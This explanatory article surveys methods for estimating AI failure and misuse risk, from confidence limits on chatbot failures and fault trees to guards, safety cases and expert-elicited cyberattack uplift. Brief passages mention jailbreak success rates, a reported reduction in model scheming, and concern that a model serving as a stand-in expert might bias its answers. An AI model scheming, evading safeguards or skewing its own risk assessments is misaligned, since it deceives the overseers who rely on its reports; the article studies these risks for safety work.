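HIP-LLM reports ranges of probability because of how it handles prior beliefs. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, an initial belief about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When there are few results, the choice of prior can make a real difference, and experts may be unable to state theirs exactly. HIP-LLM therefore repeats the calculation with a whole set of priors and reports the lowest and highest results. The researchers explain the idea with a coin that lands heads three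 times in ten. A single prior gives an estimate of 0.36 for the probability of heads, while their set of priors gives anything from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which does not match its own formula.)

More test results narrow such a range, but they reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the prior and the sample size. If the weights are wrong, more testing narrows the range around the wrong number.

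An engineer can carry a range through a fault tree by calculating the top event's probability twice, once with the low ends and once with the high ends. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues did the equivalent in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), using a Bayesian network and ranges from HIP-LLM. Their system looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. Three language models read the same page from the European Chemicals Agency, and the system keeps the statements that at least two of the models report.

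The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances. From the models' separate results, they calculated that the combined system would fail on 3.6 to 6.2 per cent of demands. The combined answers from the same runs gave a failure rate of 1.2 to 5.0 per cent. The overlap is encouraging, but ten runs on one substance are not ten independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the calculated range widened to between 4.8 and 40.7 per cent. The method produced a number for the diagram, but nine substances were too few for it to be useful.

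### A claim about billing disputes

Zhao's example of a well-formed claim concerns a customer-support service built on a language model. The service reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answers billing questions and can recommend passing the case to a human, but it can't change the account. The company will accept a particular version of the service only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of billing-dispute conversations that end in a serious failure is below 2.5 per cent.

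A serious failure here is one graded 3 or higher for severity, such as materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is settled. The claim covers a specified population of customers for a stated period. A change to the model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves may require a new assessment.

Suppose that tests put the probability of a serious failure at 1.8 per cent, with an upper limit of 2.9 per cent. The estimate meets the criterion but the upper limit does not, so the company should not accept the service on this evidence. The service may still be reliable enough, and more testing might settle the matter. If conversations were independent and sampling were the only source of uncertainty, about 12 failures in 670 conversations would give these figures. At the same failure rate, about 1,500 conversations would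 bring the upper limit just below 2.5 per cent.

Those numbers are manageable because 2.5 per cent is a lenient target by car industry standards. To support a limit of one in a million with the same confidence, the company would need about 3 million conversations without a serious failure. Sampling like this suits services that can tolerate a failure every hundred or thousand conversations, but it becomes impractical well before failure rates get as low as those carmakers set for collisions.

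The severity grade partly addresses an objection from automotive engineers. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues write that software reliability ignores how much worse some failures are than others. Their example is that missing a person on the road is worse than missing a parking space. To define reliability, they first narrow the task to detecting pedestrians ahead of the car in urban areas, usually at speeds below 60 km/h, with a network that stops learning once it is in use. Zhao narrows his service in much the same way.

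Even so, his example combines three different failures into one percentage. A fault tree that ends in the disclosure of private data needs the rate of disclosures alone. If one in fifty serious failures were a disclosure, the disclosure rate would be 0.036 per cent, and the company would need far more conversations to estimate it.

### Where the method stops

Zhao presents his paper as a research agenda. Earlier studies support individual parts of the procedure, but nobody has tested all of it, from the choice of users to the final confidence limit, against what later happened in a real service. He expects some cases to have no good answer, because several failure rates may fit the data equally well if a group of users is small or the graders all share the same bias. In those cases, he would have the assessor give a cautious upper limit or say that the evidence does not support the claim.

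The method doesn't yet extend fully to agents. HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which rules out an agent that builds on its own earlier actions. For an agent, one trial might be an entire assignment, and the assessor would have to examine the steps as well as the result, because an agent can do damage on the way to the right answer. The profile would have to include the agent's tools, its permissions and when people step in. Some of those tools and outside services will change even if the model does not. Zhao leaves a full framework for agents to future research.

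He also excludes attackers who adapt and assigns them to a separate security analysis, because they choose their inputs in response to the defences and need not follow any operational profile. For safety, he also considers a low average failure probability insufficient without an analysis of the possible harms, who is exposed to them and what would limit the damage.

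## Second view: define the use and the hazards before any rate

Zhao starts with the users and works towards a failure rate. Other safety engineers agree with him that a general-purpose model has no meaningful failure rate until someone specifies its use. But they would next ask how the system could hurt people in that use, and only then whether they need a rate. Some think they could then estimate a rate for a narrow enough system, while others would manage the risk without one.

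### Failures that come from the design

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that fault trees and similar techniques from hardware safety are unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed them for parts that fail at random, such as electronics that radiation can damage. For these parts, engineers know what each one should do, how long it usually lasts and how long a repair takes. Software failures are systematic. In Khlaaf's example, two threads of a program use the same variable at the wrong moment, and only a change to the design will prevent the failure from recurring. She concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and wouldn't help engineers find the design problems.

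Makers of conventional safety software avoid this problem by setting a target for each safety function, often as a probability of failure on demand, and choosing development methods strict enough for that target. They don't count failures to show that they have met it. Khlaaf thinks this approach is also largely unavailable for AI, because methods such as formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, don't yet transfer to learned models. Engineers design the training process but can't tell from that design what the model will learn.

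Khlaaf's objection fits some techniques better than others, and in a fault tree it is strongest against the numbers. Most of her detailed criticism concerns failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers take one part at a time and work out what happens if it fails. That can miss accidents in which every part works but the combination is dangerous. A fault tree starts from the accident, and the analyst can include a design flaw or a person's mistake as a root cause as easily as a broken part. Khlaaf also notes that engineers use fault trees to set targets for control systems.

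### When a systematic fault looks random

Zhao defended those numbers by arguing that assessors don't know which inputs will cause a failure or when they will arrive. Whether an engineer needs a failure rate for a fault depends on what they know about it. Suppose a billing program crashes every 29 February. An engineer who knows this can predict the date of the next crash and doesn't need a failure rate. An engineer who knows only that the program has crashed five times in twenty years would estimate one crash every four years, which is correct as an average.

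With a language model, everyone is in the position of the engineer who has only the crash record. Nobody can list all the inputs that trigger a failure or predict when a known trigger will next appear. Engineers can still use a failure rate to estimate how many failures to expect.

This answers the claim that measurement is infeasible, at least for undemanding targets. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are also sceptical of learned components, but they accept that statistical testing could be enough for some AI systems that need only modest confidence. Their conditions are much like Zhao's, and they also think the usual benchmarking of AI systems falls short. They add that testers must reproduce the real environment and rule out effects such as stored data building up over time.

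Khlaaf's distinction still matters once an engineer has a rate. If a valve sticks once in a thousand demands because of random wear, adding a second valve can reduce the chance of a double failure to about one in a million. But if a program fails on one input in a thousand, a second copy fails on the same inputs, so the chance that both fail stays at one in a thousand. A language model's sampled answers may vary between runs, but a second copy will still tend to fail on the same requests. Attackers increase the difference because they can reuse any input that works, which makes the average rate a poor predictor of what will happen next.

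### A separate domain for each application

Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. She thinks it would be equally unproductive to start by assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. A company that wants to use one in several fields should assess the risks of each use separately.

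She describes a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises (which she calls the vector), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors look for hazards by working through combinations of these. In one of her examples, an image classifier for skin cancer, the application is health, the person is the end user, the vector is the training data and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data under-represent some groups, so the classifier is more likely to miss a cancer on non-white skin.

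The classifier could do this while working as its developers specified. For Khlaaf, safety includes preventing harm from a system that meets its specification. A failure rate that counted only departures from the specification would miss that harm, which is a good reason to look for hazards before counting failures.

She uses probabilities again when ranking the hazards. She rates the skin-cancer hazard as critical in severity and "probable" on a five-step scale from frequent to improbable. In another example, a language model produces biased text that harms some groups. She rates this as critical but only "occasional", which she defines as a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, or as something that will happen several times. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, and she gives no unit. If the probability were per request, a service handling 100 million requests a day could expect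 between 100,000 and 10 million harmful outputs a day.

Khlaaf leaves methods of estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper. Her bands can help a team decide which hazards to tackle first, but they could not support a claim that the risk is below a limit.

Her domains also restrict use less tightly than a car's. A car can measure its speed and hand control back to the driver when it goes too fast. A patient can ask a chatbot labelled for "health" about a tenancy dispute unless its developers enforce the label. An assessor who wanted a rate would still need an operational profile.

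### Safety of the model and safety in use

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "upstream" from "downstream" safety. Upstream safety concerns the model before anyone has chosen a use for it, for example whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a particular system in a particular setting, which is the traditional subject of safety engineering. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they start work.

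ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor. The same motor might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) may succeed tens of per cent of the time in upstream evaluations, while downstream targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, or even fewer. They do not tie the jailbreak figure to a particular model, and such figures vary with the model and the attack. They say that whether the gap between these rates is unacceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream evaluations largely leave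 out.

The two figures have different denominators. A jailbreak rate is the share of attacks that succeed, while the target counts failures among all operations. If one attack in five succeeds and one request in a million is an attack, one request in 5 million will be a successful attack. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the figure rises to one in 5,000. Persistence also matters, because an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An engineer could use a jailbreak rate in a fault tree, but only alongside estimates of how often people attack this particular service and what the model can do once its safeguards have failed.

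An early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework called for a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues point out that for the most severe harms, any number above zero seems too many. They propose counting each time a safeguard has to act as an incident. These events would be common enough to count, but to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, assessors would also need the probability that every remaining safeguard fails.

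They would also like model developers to pass their findings on to the engineers who build products. For example, the developers' testing might show that a model does badly in conditions unlike its training data. Engineers adapting a driving system from France to Germany would turn that finding into specific questions, such as whether road signs have the same meaning and size in both countries, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. McDermid and colleagues call this idea speculative. Engineers can identify a deviation in a pump's flow because they know what the flow should be, but it is harder to say what a general-purpose model's output should be.

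### Guards that engineers can trust

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not depend on the model's failure rate at all, partly because testing for a very low rate takes too long. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for some number of hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again. To support a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the level expected of airliners, testers would need about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, without a failure.

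Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that software has no faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as it has in testing. After 10,000 failure-free hours of testing, they could justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and the record from those hours would then support the next period. But engineers can inspect little of what a learned model has learned, so they struggle to justify the initial confidence the calculation requires.

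Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put conventional software, which they call a guard, around the AI to check what it does and override it when necessary. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and a conventional guidance system takes over if it leaves.

A guard can make it unnecessary to estimate the model's failure rate in a fault tree. Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds, but ordinary code blocks any refund above £100 unless a manager approves it. In a fault tree for unapproved large refunds, an AND gate joins two events: the agent attempts such a refund, and the code fails to block it. Suppose, for illustration, that the code fails once in 100,000 attempts. The engineer can assume that the agent attempts an unapproved large refund every time, much as carmakers first assume that the car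 always does the wrong thing. Even then, no more than one refund in 100,000 will be large and unapproved. If tests showed that the agent attempted this only once in 1,000 refunds, the figure would fall to one in 100 million, but the company may not need that evidence.

The guard does not protect against hazards its designers did not consider. The agent could still pay the same customer £99 fifty times. The code also cannot detect whether the agent has given a customer false information about a bill.

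Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this limit. A guard needs its own reliable picture of the situation, and often only another learned system can supply one. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same picture would have shared the error. Similarly, a guard against racial bias in a language model's decisions may need its own learned component to infer people's race if the data do not include it.

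Some outputs are easier to check. A conventional tool may be able to verify a schedule or a piece of software, and then it doesn't matter how the model produced it. For decisions about people, the system can repeat the calculation with race or gender changed and compare the answers, although Bloomfield and Rushby describe the resulting evidence as weak.

Simple guards can also be too crude. A car that brakes hard at every unidentified object will annoy its passengers and endanger the traffic behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a set of guards, each for a very small operating domain, or "micro-ODD". In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On an open highway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the car earlier. Another component, which must also be trustworthy, would recognise the current domain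 and choose the guard. They think this task may be simple enough to perform without AI, but they report no tests of the idea.

Narrowing the use can help with language models too. A medical-advice service doesn't need its model to answer questions about making chemical weapons. If its designers make such requests impossible, they remove a class of hazards without having to estimate how often the model would have answered.

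### Working without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, go further and set probabilities aside for most current systems built on language models. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the possible harmful events, multiply the yearly frequency of each (f) by its consequences (c), and add the results:

R = Σ f × c

Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for such systems, because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong or estimate how often it will, particularly when attackers adapt. They instead offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, finance and other fields. A company might pass a model's outputs through several kinds of filter, set up decoys for attackers, or have the system hand over to a person whenever something unusual happens. The catalogue includes fault trees as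 a way to trace causes without calculating anything.

The evidence for the catalogue is thin. Gutfraind and Bier describe one trial, on a system that answered questions from a store of documents and sometimes made things up. Reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the team had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. The team evidently got ideas from the catalogue, but these percentages do not measure whether the system's answers became more accurate.

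Leaving out the numbers can also lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. A common rule in safety design is to eliminate single points of failure, meaning faults that can cause an accident on their own. In the small tree for a car that fails to brake, engineers following that rule would work on the brakes first, although a better camera would reduce the risk far more.

Gutfraind and Bier accept that their approach has drawbacks. They expect engineers to use probabilities more as data accumulate, because doing so may help them find cheaper ways to reduce risk. They also warn that overlapping safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of failure, as happened at Three Mile Island.

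Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is another method that doesn't use probabilities. Analysts first map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For each action a controller can take, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. They call the dangerous cases unsafe control actions and then work out how each could happen.

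For the refund agent, one unsafe control action would be a supervisor suspending it too late during a run of wrong payments. This can happen even when every part works. The payment system correctly executes the agent's instructions, and the supervisor acts promptly on a report that arrives only once a day. An engineer who looked only for component failures could easily miss the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and organisations used the technology. Both systems had specific functions, so analysts could draw a diagram of the controllers and their feedback. For a general-purpose model, much of that diagram would be guesswork because analysts don't know in advance who will use the model or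 for what.

STPA could give an analyst better basic events for a fault tree, but not their probabilities. The analysis of the refund agent shows that late suspension is dangerous, but not whether to expect it every week or once in the company's lifetime.

Any list of hazards may also be incomplete. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. She says nobody had anticipated it, and that by May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Measuring the rate of all unexplained hard braking would have revealed the problem even if no analyst had thought of it. Counting failures in use has this advantage, provided someone can recognise them.

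### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have taken up the safety case, another tool from safety engineering. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular context, and backs each one with evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept that the context will often be open-ended use by many people. Their illustrative example defines unacceptable risk as at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

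The evidence in the example includes tests of dangerous capabilities, expert opinion on where to set the limits, and reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave. The example doesn't calculate a yearly probability from this evidence, so there is no measured rate to compare with its target. This is not a failed estimate, since Buhl and colleagues stress that they are only showing what a safety case might look like.

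Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this line of work for starting too late and concentrating on showing that a finished model does nothing dangerous in tests. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues would identify hazards first, then document how developers controlled each one, from the choice of training data until the model's retirement. They also question definitions of harm that start at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, because the same flaw could cause smaller harm first.

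They accept qualitative arguments and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. In one of their examples, developers cannot remove all knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons from the training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add more safeguards. Someone in the company then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. With only qualitative arguments, that person has a record of what the developers did but no measure of how much risk is left.

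Feakins and colleagues do cite one measured improvement. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a training method had reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The fall is evidence that the training helped in the situations tested. To decide whether the remaining scheming is acceptable, a company would also need to know how often similar situations arise in use and what harm scheming would cause in them.

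Multiplying probability by severity is also difficult for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that an existential catastrophe would appear to have infinite severity. Any probability above zero, whether one in ten or one in a trillion, then gives an infinite risk. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation that requires a company to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But a company cannot apply that test without estimating how much risk the next safeguard would remove, and if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is too high. The principle can guide decisions about limited harms, but it gives no stopping point for an existential catastrophe unless someone first puts a finite value on the harm.

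## Third view: model how AI changes an attacker's chances

Some researchers try to estimate the risk from deliberate misuse by modelling the attack itself. A fault tree can include a language model as a component that fails, but here the danger is that the model works well, for instance by writing working ransomware for a criminal. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls this a competence-based hazard, or "succeeding at something we don't want". The opposite is an incompetence-based hazard, such as missing a pedestrian.

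In a tree for a cyberattack, the top event is the attacker's success and the basic events are the steps the attacker has to complete. AI changes the probabilities of these events, so it doesn't need a basic event of its own. Researchers call the resulting increase in the attacker's chances, or in the harm done, uplift.

Hardly anyone can measure these probabilities, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. Researchers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists when frequency data are missing. The US nuclear regulator also uses this method.

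### One step of one attack

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried this on a small scale in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a cybercrime group that targets a large American company with tailored emails, installs malware and steals data or money. They asked experts about only one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of completing this step without AI at 25 per cent.

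The researchers described the AI's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that lists the fastest human team's time for each. They picked five exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts how likely the group was to succeed if that exercise was the hardest its language model could solve. The experts gave an estimate, discussed it with others and revised it.

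They thought the language models of the time would raise the group's chances from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks would raise them to between 40 and 65 per cent.

That last range is wide because the experts' two discussion groups came to disagree. For the easiest task, all seven experts put the chance of success between 25.5 and 30 per cent. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, three experts in one group gave 55 to 60 per cent and two in the other gave 33 per cent. The researchers had excluded two people who misunderstood the question. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that tidy exercises leave out, and that few people know how to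 use a language model well for it.

The average of the five estimates is 48 per cent, which none of the experts gave. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the number of successful attacks would more than double under the first group's estimates and rise by about a third under the second group's. An engineer who saw only the average would not know that the experts disagreed on whether skill at hacking exercises carries over to real crime. The estimates are also closer to two independent opinions than to five, because the experts discussed them within their groups before revising them. One expert moved from 40 to 55 per cent after hearing the others.

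The format may have affected the answers too. Experts had 15 minutes per task, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. They also wanted to know how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. Experts who assumed different defences could give different estimates even if they agreed about AI.

### From one step to a yearly loss

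In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for modelling whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

Analysts first choose the scenarios. In the cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. They drop those that are unrealistic, rare or similar to another scenario, and those that AI would hardly affect. The nine that remain range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

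They then break each scenario into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per successful attack

To estimate the probability of success, the analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They keep the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, so the attacker has to succeed at all of them, as at an AND gate. Within a tactic, several techniques may each be enough, so these go under an OR gate. The analysts considered drawing a detailed attack tree for a typical network, but there is little data at that level, and the tree might have needed more estimates than experts could supply.

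The third step is to estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The analysts rely on crime statistics, past cases and incident reports, and an outside expert reviews the figures. They once tested this review by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test shows that the reviewer read critically, but noticing an implausible figure is easier than confirming that a plausible one is right.

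Fourth, the analysts decide what evidence about AI to use. They link each factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model has to find, exploit or fix. Neither benchmark tests how well a model can manipulate people, which phishing depends on. For the phishing factors, the experts have to guess from a model's technical ability how persuasive its emails would be.

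Next, experts answer a question like the one in the pilot for each factor at each of about five levels of AI ability. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them.

Finally, a computer combines the answers in a Bayesian network, the type of diagram that BMW's engineers use for late detections. The benchmark results at the root of the network feed into the factors, so a more capable model can raise several factors together. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible losses.

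The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and an attacker who has reached a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. These estimates are difficult to make, though, because an attacker may move through a network a dozen times and the expert must give one probability for all of those moves.

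Invented figures show how the factors combine. Suppose that 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is:

100 × 50 × 0.04 × $200,000 = $40 million

If AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20 per cent each, the chance of success by half and the damage by 10 per cent, the total becomes:

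120 × 60 × 0.06 × $220,000 ≈ $95 million

Each of the four changes is modest, but together they more than double the damage. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who slightly overstates each factor will greatly overstate the total.

### Ransomware against small firms

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. In it, criminals in the middle of a five-level scale of ability break into a small company through software exposed to the internet. They steal its data, encrypt its files and demand money. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, then revise those 50 estimates after a discussion. This process takes weeks or months.

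The researchers calculated the yearly damage for two kinds of AI. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55 per cent of Cybench and a coding agent from OpenAI was credited with 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. The experts expected both kinds to increase the damage, and the hypothetical model to increase it more.

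They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

At least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes are below the average, and a small number of very high ones account for much of the expected loss. A decision-maker might reasonably care more about the chance that damage exceeds some amount than about this average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and think analysts should model rare, extreme losses separately, because experts find them hard to judge by intuition.

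An expert's range is only useful if it reflects how unsure that expert ought to be. Experts whose best guess is far from everyone else's have a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues tested whether they did by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the expert's distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were probably too confident or not confident enough, and a simulation that samples from their ranges will reproduce the mistake. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the estimate without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

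### Language models as stand-in experts

The nine scenarios together need thousands of estimates, far more than human experts could supply. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also gave Claude the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with people's.

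Claude's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three quantities were each 70 per cent too low, their product would be 97 per cent too low. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in damage was in places more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues suspect that the results for the other scenarios are too low for this reason, but nobody knows which set of estimates is more accurate.

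Claude's answers were also less consistent. Claude sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a model that can solve a harder task, but such a model can by definition also solve the easier ones, so its uplift should never be smaller. Claude's stated uncertainty also did not grow steadily with the AI's ability, as the human experts' did, even though nobody has yet observed the most capable model.

The calculations show that AI at the October 2025 level increases the expected yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase is for phishing by amateurs, where Claude's reasons included help with writing personal emails and collecting information about victims. Expected damage rises significantly further with the hypothetical model that solves every task. The factors driving the increase vary by scenario. AI brings in more attackers in some and makes each attack more likely to succeed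 in others.

For espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, the calculations show that AI *reduces* the damage. Claude's explanation was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But some of the fall comes from the method. For quantities, it takes the mean of an estimate as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

As an invented example, suppose that without AI, the damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $15 million. The mean is $4 million. Now suppose Claude estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, with a narrow range of $2 million to $3 million. The mean falls to $2.5 million, even though the most likely damage has risen. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way. A drop in estimated risk that arises because one estimator was more confident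 than another is not evidence that AI helps defenders.

Two simplifications probably make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. An analyst could account for safeguards by multiplying the estimate by the probability that an attacker gets past them, which is where a jailbreak rate would enter the calculation. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because even the most advanced AI models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

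### Bands instead of precise probabilities

SaferAI's method gives detailed answers about a few scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, aim to cover as many kinds of harm as possible, in less detail. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their framework covers a model's mistakes as well as its misuse.

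Like Khlaaf, they doubt that standard fault trees suit AI, and add that an AI system may find routes to harm that no analyst included in the tree. The framework therefore starts by listing the system's characteristics in four categories: what it can do (capabilities), what it knows (domain knowledge), what it has access to (affordances) and where harm could occur (impact domains).

For each of these characteristics, such as knowledge of computer security, assessors suppose that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace the pathway from that characteristic to people, society or the natural world, working forwards and backwards. A pathway might start with a model's knowledge of psychology, continue through access to an email account and end with stolen savings. Assessors also consider how harm could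 grow as it spreads, and whether a strength and a weakness might combine. For example, a system that is good at planning but bad at noticing side effects could competently carry out a dangerous plan.

For each pathway, assessors place the severity and likelihood in broad bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues think that precise probabilities would be unjustified for events with little or no history. As Murray and colleagues summarise the framework, the two judgements lead to one of ten risk levels, and assessors can estimate likelihood with this formula:

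P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A report card then brings together the results for all the pathways.

Bands make people less likely to read too much into a number, but if assessors can place each of the three probabilities only within a factor of ten, the product could still lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Bands can also hide improvements, because a safeguard that halves the risk will often leave it in the same band. The report card would then give a company no reason to pay for that safeguard.

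Murray and colleagues call the framework systematic but think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They avoid that problem by using only nine scenarios of their own, which leave out most possible attacks.

### Numbers without a test track

A carmaker that doubts a sensor's failure probability can stage the blocked lane another thousand times, but nobody can run such a test for the probability that a criminal group with a better language model will break into a company. Supporters of this approach take the problem seriously. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, and people who developed both SaferAI's method and the framework of bands co-wrote it.

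They describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models.

Models of cybercrime should be easier to check, because cybercrime happens every day. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. But estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Every estimate of uplift also needs a comparison with what criminals would have achieved without AI, and that will become harder to find out as more of them adopt it.

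Uplift studies are the closest equivalent to testing a car on a track. Researchers give people a task, such as a hacking challenge, let only some of them use an AI system, and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such results to check individual parts of a risk model. If experts expect AI to double novices' success at one step and a trial shows an increase of a tenth, analysts can correct that estimate even though they cannot test the whole model. But researchers cannot run a trial with a foreign intelligence service or with an AI system that does not exist yet.

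Analysts can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the model's conclusion changes, or check whether the same factors come out as most important when different experts supply the numbers. These tests mostly show which inputs need better evidence. A model that passes them may still be wrong, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve it, because each new factor may be related to the existing ones. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the factors are independent and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI's network captures some of these relationships by linking the factors to benchmark results, but estimating the rest would require still more judgements from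 the same few experts.

Using language models as the experts is circular, because an AI system then helps judge how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues worry that a more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. They don't reject the practice, because human experts are scarce, but they want people to oversee it and researchers to test it against known outcomes.

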